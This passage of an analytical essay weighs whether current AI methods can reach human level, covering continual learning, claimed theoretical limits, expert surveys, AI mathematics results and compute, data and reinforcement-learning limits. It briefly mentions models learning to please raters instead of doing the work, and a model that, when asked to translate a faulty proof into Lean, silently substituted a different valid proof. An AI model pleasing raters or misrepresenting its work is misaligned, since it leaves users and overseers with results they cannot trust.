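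More pretraining would not change this, because the facts in question are private or do not exist until the job begins. Continuing to train the model on its daily work could teach it those facts, but the same parameters serve many skills, so improving one can damage others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In Majumdar's recent mathematical account, training on a single task shifts the network's limited capacity towards that task, and performance drops more on tasks whose outputs have a different internal structure. So a model that learned a client's bookkeeping every night might get slightly worse at chemistry.

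Jobs also provide little feedback. Reinforcement learning relies on many attempts at the same problem, while an employee may get a single email criticizing one report. Karpathy argues that models learn little even from many attempts, because a solution thousands of tokens long gets a single score, and training then reinforces all of it, including the wrong turns.

Developers have four main workarounds:

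| Workaround | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The model receives the full record of earlier work as input | Records outgrow the input, and relevant details get harder to pick out |
| Memory files | The agent writes notes and reads them later | Anything it did not record or could not put into words |
| Retrieval | A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the input | Documents that matter but do not resemble the query |
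| Retraining | Developers update the parameters every few weeks or months | Private or rare lessons, and anything learned since the last update |

Simple arithmetic shows the limits of long context. A job that generates 20,000 words a day produces nearly 5 million words in a working year, or more than 6 million tokens. An input of a million tokens would hold about two months of it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe a further problem, which they call softmax crowding. The network gives each earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to one. If one relevant token scores $m$ points above $n$ equally irrelevant ones, its share is

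$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + n}$$

To keep half of the attention, the token needs a lead of $m = \ln n$, which is 6.9 among a thousand other tokens and 13.8 among a million. The required lead only doubles over this thousandfold increase, so a longer input makes the token harder to attend to but doesn't seem to impose a ceiling.

Patel's objection to memory files is more fundamental. In a June 2025 essay, he imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. No set of instructions would produce a saxophonist, because the skill comes from practice. But the example may be misleading, because lawyers and accountants already keep much of their knowledge in files so that a colleague can take over. The argument depends on how much of a professional's first-year improvement could be written down, and nobody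 has measured this well. An experiment could compare agents that keep notes with people over six months in the same job. If the agents improved as much as the people, the lack of parameter updates would matter little for learning on the job.

Patel does not think the problem is permanent. According to *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, by December 2025 he expected solutions to arrive gradually, much as models' ability to learn from examples in their input did. His argument is therefore about the limits of present methods, and it would no longer be convincing if developers solved continual learning with a modest change to those methods.

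### Mathematical limits

Some researchers claim to have proved that language models have limits that scaling cannot remove. Such a proof would establish a ceiling below human level only if people with the same information can exceed the limit.

Mohsin and colleagues start with a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. They list all possible language models as $h_0, h_1, h_2$ and so on, and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. They then define the "correct" answer to $s_0$ as something other than what $h_0$ outputs, the correct answer to $s_1$ as something other than what $h_1$ outputs, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input, whatever its architecture or training method.

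Their proof of a stronger claim, that every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs, contains a slip. It pairs input $k$ with model $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so it guarantees only one error per model. Pairing the inputs with models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would repair the proof, because each model would then be matched with infinitely many inputs.

The repaired theorem still has little bearing on whether models can reach human level. Its answers count as correct only because the proof defines them to contradict the models, and they need not answer any question a client would ask. If a person's answers could in principle be computed, that person could be added to the proof's list of models and would fail in the same way.

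Mohsin and colleagues also use Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A language model that attempts this must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers for those programs would produce the algorithm that Turing ruled out. But no known method lets people decide every case either. Programmers work around this by setting time limits and proving that particular programs stop, and a model can do both.

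Their remaining general results concern memory. A network of finite size cannot store unlimited arbitrary facts, and learning $m$ unrelated yes-or-no facts takes a number of examples that grows slightly faster than $m$. People cannot memorise a telephone directory from a few entries either, so they look numbers up. The parts of the paper that bear more on professional work, such as the crowding of long inputs, concern particular designs, and the paper proposes remedies. Majumdar calls this type of theorem an existence proof, which shows that failures must occur but not how many to expect on a given task.

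His own paper tries to supply that number. Let $X$ be what the model receives, $Y$ the output that the user wants, and $C$ any relevant context missing from $X$. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the wanted output before anyone reads the request, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that uncertainty which the request removes. Suppose a client might want any of eight colours for a logo, all equally likely, and the request narrows them to two. The uncertainty was 3 bits and the request removes 2, so $R^*$ is 2/3. (This is a share of uncertainty and not a success rate. The best possible guess would be right half the time.)

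Majumdar proves that no model can exceed $R^*$, whatever its size or design. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem stating that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Since the model's output depends only on $X$ and chance, it cannot carry more information about $Y$ than $X$ does.

A human designer who saw only the request would face the same limit. One who had worked for the client before might know that she dislikes green and would do better, but only because that knowledge is part of $C$. Majumdar therefore divides the gap between $R^*$ and 1 into a part that extra context could close and a part that it could not, because the client has no settled preference. Giving the model a file that records her dislike of green raises its limit to match the designer's. The part that context cannot close limits people and models equally. For formal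 proofs and fully specified code, $R^*$ is already 1, provided that any program that meets the specification counts as correct.

Majumdar's comparison of benchmarks fits this pattern. On mathematics tests where the leading models' scores have converged, they are near full marks, but on most writing tests they have converged well below that. Human writers would have to take the same tests to show whether the lower scores reflect a shortfall in AI. The theorem does, however, help clarify the continual-learning dispute. If an experienced employee's advantage consists of context that somebody could write down, developers can supply it to a model. If much of it is context that the employee cannot express, a model may stay below the employee until it can acquire that context itself, even though the theorem classes the gap as closable.

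### The AAAI survey and the AI100 study

The most-cited evidence that experts agree with the sceptics is a survey AAAI published in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder reported this under a headline about language models, and Fortune presented it as support for LeCun.

AAAI's phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so doubts about all of them include doubts about language models. But "scaling up" leaves out other kinds of improvement, so someone who expected today's networks to reach human level after a few changes in training could honestly have answered "unlikely". The result is therefore good evidence that respondents doubted scale alone would be enough, but weaker evidence that they expected the whole current paradigm to stop short of human level.

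The AAAI result also depends on who answered. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robotics, so the 76% does not mean 361 of the 475 respondents. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older approach that uses explicit rules and logic. That may reflect expertise, or the kind of researcher who belongs to AAAI. The respondents also answered before most of the progress in reasoning models.

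The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its November 2026 report attributes the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) says the panel finds that scaling is now meeting limits on data and compute, which moves the frontier towards reasoning and towards using more compute when a model answers. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that new high-quality data is running short, that compute for the leading models costs too much, and that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

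Despite that headline, these are limits on inputs, not a ceiling on capability. The panel expects reasoning to take over from scaling, and reasoning is already part of the current paradigm. It also says that if the present pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. AI100 is also not fully independent of the AAAI report, because Michael Wooldridge chaired the AI100 panel and was a member of AAAI's, and Peter Norvig contributed to both.

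### How one sceptic's predictions have fared

In March 2025, Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that the same pattern would continue through GPT-6. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Scores rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, his broader prediction that gains would fade was wrong.

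He could respond that his prediction was about much larger pretraining runs, and that he had already noted that OpenAI seemed to plan to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of existing products. AI100's account of the frontier moving towards reasoning fits his doubts about pretraining. He also predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps", which makes this part of his forecast almost impossible to refute with benchmarks.

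Ruthenis was more clearly wrong about agency, by which he meant staying on course through a long, complicated task. He thought models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been and would improve slowly. METR's time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. Ruthenis had objected in advance that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. That is a fair reason to discount the length of the horizon, but it does not explain why the horizon grew so much.

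Ruthenis's prediction that reinforcement learning would not generalise far beyond tasks that are easy to check is still open. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results, which fits his prediction. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and persuasion has no simple automatic check. Their result does not establish where the skill came from, so it is only weak evidence against his prediction.

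Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. Epoch declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, so he was right about the direction and somewhat early. But he did not expect longer reasoning to lead to mathematics being "solved", and said that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many have proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Ruthenis never defined "solved", and the manuscripts may not meet his standard, but they bring that condition much closer to being met. If it were met, the predictions in doubt would include his main one, that in the 2030s language models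 will be useful tools throughout the economy and nothing more.

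## The case that the current approach will reach human level

People who expect the current paradigm to reach human level see Ruthenis's failed predictions as part of a pattern in which critics announce a limit and AI then passes it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that he was a sceptic by temperament but had given up his doubts after a decade of watching new abilities appear with more compute. He saw no technical obstacle ahead as long as AI kept getting resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued since 2017 that clever techniques matter far less than compute, broad data, long training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. He sees reinforcement learning as one more objective to scale up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that deep learning might be less than ten years from superintelligence,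 and that an important scientific problem could justify devoting a whole data centre to solving it.

The independent forecasters at the AI Futures Project assume less about the current approach. In *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario, language-model agents first automate coding and then help invent the forms of memory and learning they lack. The current approach only has to get good enough to speed up research into improving it, as in the worked example with the ceiling at 125.

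Clark, Amodei and Pachocki all work for companies that need investors to believe them. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on AI and capitalism, pointed out in November 2024 that the people with the best information about AI also have the most money at stake. It included Sutskever, whose company has much less funding than its rivals and benefits if scale matters less. Because of these incentives, their arguments deserve more weight than how confident they sound.

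### Four years of predicted walls

Language models' unreliability has not stopped their other abilities from improving. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Gary Marcus argued that larger models would remain unreliable and that scaling laws measured word prediction, not understanding. Much of this was accurate, as models invented facts then and still do. But OpenAI released more capable models, ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. The gains came partly from more pretraining, which Marcus had doubted, and partly from reinforcement learning on people's ratings, which made models much better at following instructions.

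In November 2024, employees of the leading companies told reporters that their next models were disappointing. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than expected, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. Good new training text was getting scarce, and training Orion on text written by AI had made it too similar to earlier models. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

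These reports were largely right about pretraining, but the scaling law also predicted a smaller jump. When OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Karpathy offered the rule of thumb that each half-step in the company's version numbers meant about ten times the pretraining compute. By that rule, GPT-4 had a hundred times the compute of GPT-3, and GPT-4.5 had ten times the compute of GPT-4. With the 2022 constants, a hundredfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's scale lowers the loss by 0.123, and a further tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.036. GPT-3 was not Chinchilla, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that people expected a larger improvement than the formula predicted.

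OpenAI had already introduced the new source of gains two months before the reports, when it released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on an earlier example from poker, where letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But the newsletter also notes that, in OpenAI's own chart for o1, each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute.

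With OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-4.5, we can compare the gains from extra pretraining with those from training models to reason at length. On a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-4o scored 9% and GPT-4.5 scored 37%, so extra pretraining had clearly helped. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason at length, scored 87%. People who tried GPT-4.5 mostly found it slightly better at many things and very expensive. That was a fair assessment of the model but a poor guide to where AI was going, because companies were already shifting effort to the method behind o3-mini.

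GPT-5 had a similarly muted reception in August 2025. OpenAI had encouraged high expectations, and on launch day a fault in the system that chose between quick answers and long reasoning made the model seem worse than it was. GPT-5 was also only modestly better than o3, which paying users had been using for months. It scored much higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the gain was spread over so many intermediate releases that none felt like a leap. Scores on the index kept rising afterwards, as companies trained agents to use tools on increasingly long tasks.

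How much should this record reassure anyone about the next wall? Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough answer for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate. After $n$ successes and no failures, the chance that the next $k$ attempts all succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

Orion and GPT-4.5 are the same model, so they count as one obstacle, which makes three that AI has overcome so far. Laplace's rule of succession then gives an 80% chance of overcoming the next one, but only a 57% chance of overcoming the next three. If GPT-5 and Orion also count as one obstacle, because long reasoning was the answer to both, the figures fall to 75% and 50%. The rule also treats all obstacles as equally hard, and continual learning may be harder than any of the earlier ones.

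Defenders can reply that the rescues were not luck, because large companies try many methods at once and move money to whichever works. A disappointment in one method therefore speeds up the others, which makes another rescue likely but not certain. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Amodei himself said in 2024 that he saw no sign of progress levelling off, but that it "could stop at any time".

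The addition of long reasoning and agents also makes the current paradigm hard to define. In 2022, the method was mostly pretraining. If long reasoning and agents count as the same paradigm, so could anything developers add later, and the claim that the current paradigm will reach human level could never be proved wrong. The claim becomes testable if the paradigm is defined in advance as the methods developers already use, which excludes continual learning. If AI reaches human level only after developers add continual learning, the claim was false, even if the same companies get there with the same kind of network.

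If we apply this rule to 2022, the critics deserve more credit than they usually get. Nobody has shown that pretraining and human ratings alone could have produced today's systems. The history is therefore better evidence that researchers will find the next method than that they won't need one. In the formula that treats a ceiling as uncertain, this history supports a higher $r'$ at least as much as a lower $p$.

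### Abilities that improve by degrees

The second argument is that the abilities sceptics consider missing are present but weak. If models had no capacity for planning or for handling unfamiliar cases, more training of the same kind would leave their success rate near zero. Defenders say the rate has instead started low and risen, as it should if the capacity is weak.

Mathematics is the proponents' best example. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems meant to be solvable only by top human experts. Between those dates, developers mainly changed how they trained the networks and how long they let them reason. As far as outsiders know, they did not adopt a new architecture. Over the same period, AI also scored higher on unfamiliar puzzles, and agents became able to finish longer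 software tasks.

Scores could be rising for two reasons, though. Models may be getting better at generalising, or developers may be training them on more kinds of problem, so that fewer test questions are unfamiliar. The second would be some progress, but it would not answer Sutskever, who objects to the 10,000 hours of practice models need, not to how well they perform afterwards. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could invent a task, such as applying a made-up tax code, and count how many worked examples each generation of models needs to reach 90% accuracy. A fall from 1,000 examples to 100 to 10 would show that efficient learning is itself a matter of degree.

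Continual learning fits this argument least well, because a model with fixed parameters doesn't learn on the job even a little, whereas a weak planner can still plan a little. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei answered that AI may get most of the way to human level without it. If a model already has extensive knowledge of accountancy and can read everything a client has sent, it may have little left to learn from six months on the job. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, which suggests he doesn't want to rely on that answer.

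### New results in mathematics

Ruthenis claims that language models can solve only close variants of problems whose solutions were in their training data. If so, they should fail on problems that nobody has solved. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, but the first well-known claim of success was false. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing solutions in papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the problems, did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

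In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. Bloom called the results "big news". OpenAI put the cost at under \$2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noticed that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. Ten successes in twelve attempts would suggest much greater mathematical ability than ten in a thousand.

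*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing the attempts in advance. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of \$300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AI systems tested, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

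Two out of 68 is a low rate, but even one genuine success matters for the question of originality. Epoch AI (2026) also addresses the possibility that a model had memorised an answer. People and AI have since solved 17 of the 68 problems, and as of late October every solution had come after the published training cutoffs of all the tested models. Bloom could have missed an obscure paper again, though he had good reason to be careful this time.

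On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced the company's most famous result, a proof that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow this. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a \$1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid, which Clay's rules allow, and leaves open the case with no force.

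Three days later, Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be slow. OpenAI had published a written proof and a version in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they do not match. For example, one estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function in the written proof but five in the Lean version, so the Lean statement is weaker and rests on a different argument.

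A simpler case in their paper shows how this can happen. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof used the wrong factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The model used the correct one, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, and returned its own valid proof. Passing Lean's check therefore supports the theorem but not the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

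Outside experts have since checked two other results more thoroughly:

| Result | Announced | Outside check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills theory exists (half of a Millennium problem) | OpenAI, 26 October 2026 | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code states the right problem | OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof when the committee reported |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, 20 November 2026 | Lean specialists certified both the statement and the proof | Nobody has yet read and understood the whole argument |

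The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors. Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's own coding tool, but the verdicts came from separate checking programs. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic and said the work of understanding the proof was still ahead.

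Verifying OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October is a much bigger job, because even when a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the code states the problem named in the title. The Erdős and Riemann results are enough to refute the claim that models can only repeat solutions, so the case for originality doesn't depend on these manuscripts.

It is harder to say how much credit AI deserves. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then supplied key steps that he has not yet mastered. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people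 like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He thinks a solution to the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is probably far off.

The Navier–Stokes result has a disputed history too. OpenAI began work on it after hearing rumours that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had used drafts the two kept in its coding tool, and OpenAI denies that it did. Even without the drafts, the rumour was useful because it suggested that the problem was within reach.

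This suggests that AI has so far been strongest at finishing programmes whose direction someone else had set. It doesn't show that AI lacks originality, because people also build on earlier work and hear rumours. Much professional work also follows a direction set by someone else, but a skilled person in a senior job has to set the direction too.

The Week's *Proof* quotes a complaint from Wired that OpenAI used brute force. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens. If every agent worked for all 88 hours, the total was 880,000 hours, or 440 working years for one person. But even at that scale, blind search would not have been enough. If each step of a proof has ten plausible continuations, a proof of only 100 steps has $10^{100}$ possible paths, so the agents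 must have had good judgement about which to follow. The cost of running so many agents matters more to when such work becomes routine than to whether AI can do it.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because proofs can be checked. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right. With 10,000 independent attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of finding a correct proof is over 99.99%. Without a checker, picking one attempt at random still gives only a 1-in-1,000 chance. A checker helps reinforcement learning in the same way during training. A doctor choosing a treatment or a manager choosing a strategy has no checker like Lean, so the same model might be far less useful to them.

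One reply is that a checker judges only a finished proof. In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents worked for 88 hours before another model spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean. During those 88 hours, the agents had to decide which partial ideas were promising, which is closer to the judgement other professions need. But they may have learned that judgement from millions of checked problems, and it may apply only to mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index while trailing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Software is also easy to check, so strength in one easily checked field does not guarantee equal strength in another.

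Even within mathematics, AI has done less well at the parts that no program can check, such as choosing worthwhile problems and explaining why a result is true. Alpöge's work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he has said that the published code is full of garbage, although it compiles. At a meeting in London in October, reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job. The companies may not have tried very hard at the other parts, since a famous proof gets more attention than a readable one. Mathematicians do seem to find AI useful beyond the famous cases. Epoch found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using it, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

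For work that programs cannot check, developers can still train models on ratings, but a model may learn to please the rater instead of doing the work well. Amodei expects skills learned on verifiable tasks to generalise, and thinks they already do to some extent. But he told Patel that his main remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. If skills do not generalise well enough to those tasks, AI could keep settling famous conjectures and still fall short of a skilled person in much professional work.

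## The case that progress will slow as compute, data and money run short

Clark's optimism depends on AI continuing to get more resources. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, agrees that the current paradigm improves with more resources, but doubts that companies can keep increasing them at the present rate. He predicted in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that there would be a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He suggested that growth in compute might matter about half as much to progress as before, though he did not claim that progress itself would run at half speed.

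This argument predicts that progress will slow, not that it will stop, and it has barely been tested. Gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not slow between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Ord had partly allowed for this, because he thought companies still had some cheap gains left in reinforcement learning, and that scores on tests that ignore cost, such as METR's, might keep rising as developers spent more on each task.

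### Compute, power and money

Genewein and colleagues' estimate of fourfold growth a year in training compute covers a whole decade. At the leading companies, recent growth may be closer to fivefold. A commenter in the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), one of Ord's essays, gives figures that imply this rate. The figures are unsourced, but they usefully split the growth into parts that will run out at different times:

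| Source of growth | Over two years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 6× | 2.4× |
| More computing power per dollar | 2× | 1.4× |
| Less precise arithmetic | 2× | 1.4× |
| All three together | 24× | 4.9× |

Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, which take up fewer bits. Developers have been moving from 16 bits to 8 and may soon use 4. The commenter expects this source of growth to end at 4 bits.

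Spending contributes the most and is the hardest to sustain. The commenter puts the cost of a one-gigawatt computing system in 2026 at about \$10 billion a year. If a company's spending grew sixfold every two years, it would reach \$147 billion a year after three years. At the same cost per gigawatt, the system would need about 15 gigawatts, roughly the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. The commenter thinks the industry could in principle keep up this pace for two or three more years, but expects a gradual slowdown to start sooner.

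OpenAI's own plans also imply a slowdown. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) convert the company's spending forecasts into computing power and project that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until around 2028, then more slowly. Once spending stops growing and arithmetic cannot get any less precise, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Genewein and colleagues estimate increases about 1.5-fold a year.

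Chips could become scarce earlier, because developers need them to serve users as well as to train models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage soon if trends continue, especially for agents that work with long inputs. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running frontier models at once. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the lower figure would allow 3,300 projects of that size at the same time, which is a lot for mathematics but not many if every large firm wants to use AI on its hardest problems.

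### Text for pretraining

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text is roughly 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality, and that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The commenter in *How Well Does RL Scale?* expects text to run out when training runs reach between $10^{27}$ and $10^{28}$ operations. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, runs of that size would use between 58 trillion and 183 trillion tokens. Companies that train smaller models on more text would run out sooner.

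The exact size of the stock has only a modest effect on when it runs out. If compute grows fivefold a year, and data and parameters grow at the same rate as each other, data use grows about 2.2-fold a year, so finding twice as much text would postpone the shortage by only about ten months.

After that, developers could still enlarge the network, but with poor returns. With the 2022 scaling-law constants, a network trained on 300 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio would have a reducible loss of about 0.050. Making it infinitely large without adding data would lower this only to 0.036. (Both figures are far outside the range of the original experiments.)

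Developers can also train on synthetic data, meaning text that models write. This works best when something other than the model checks the text, such as tests that pick out the few correct programs from many attempts. Without a check, the new model also learns the old one's mistakes, and the text may be too similar to the data developers already have, as happened with Orion.

Synthetic text cannot replace facts that nobody recorded. A model can write a thousand plausible accounts of a negotiation, but they contain no new evidence about what happened. Synthetic text can replace practice more easily than experience of the world, so it helps with mathematics and programming more than with management. The data shortage would matter less if companies could keep scaling up reinforcement learning, which provides practice on problems that a program can check.

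### How much reinforcement learning can add

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord says the growth of pretraining compute stalled and companies turned to reinforcement learning in late 2024. He gives two arguments that reinforcement learning cannot replace pretraining as a source of growth, one about information and one about measured returns.

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets from predicting text and from reinforcement learning. A bit of information is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Identifying one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained network can already predict much of this, so each new token of text provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model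 may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which gives it at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. On software tasks that take a person over an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which lowers the figure to 0.000001. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than predicting text does for the same compute.

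A pass-or-fail verdict provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, the verdict provides 0.08 bits on average, because success is expected. Making a good model dependable could therefore be especially slow.

Ord accepts that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that bits vary in value. Knowing that a proof works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt. His best guess is that reinforcement learning builds deep skill in the trained tasks but little breadth. Pretraining on a broad range of human writing gave models abilities that their developers had not planned for, and he expects reinforcement learning to produce fewer of these.

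A commenter pointed out to Ord that the information argument also fails to explain diminishing returns. Even if every gain required 10,000 times more compute, each tenfold increase in compute would still add as much as before. Returns would worsen if attempts got longer during training, as they did for DeepSeek's R1 model, whose attempts grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. When the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. Ord agreed that information alone could not account for the poor returns and that longer attempts might account for part of them.

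His second argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published charts. For o1, using 100 times more compute for reasoning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later chart, for o3, is consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from 26% to 88%.

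Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Published estimates suggest that about 1,000 times more reasoning per answer would bring a similar gain. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as reasoning does, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.1. Once the two are equal, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. xAI seemed to have reached that point by July 2025 with Grok 4, which it trained in a data centre with 200,000 graphics chips. Ord calculates that a further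 millionfold increase would require a million new data centres of that size and five years of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this conclusion depends on a few points from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. It also cites smaller experiments in which one reinforcement learning algorithm improved more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and has probably improved it since. Another commenter guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, not 3 times.

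These differences matter because they change an exponent:

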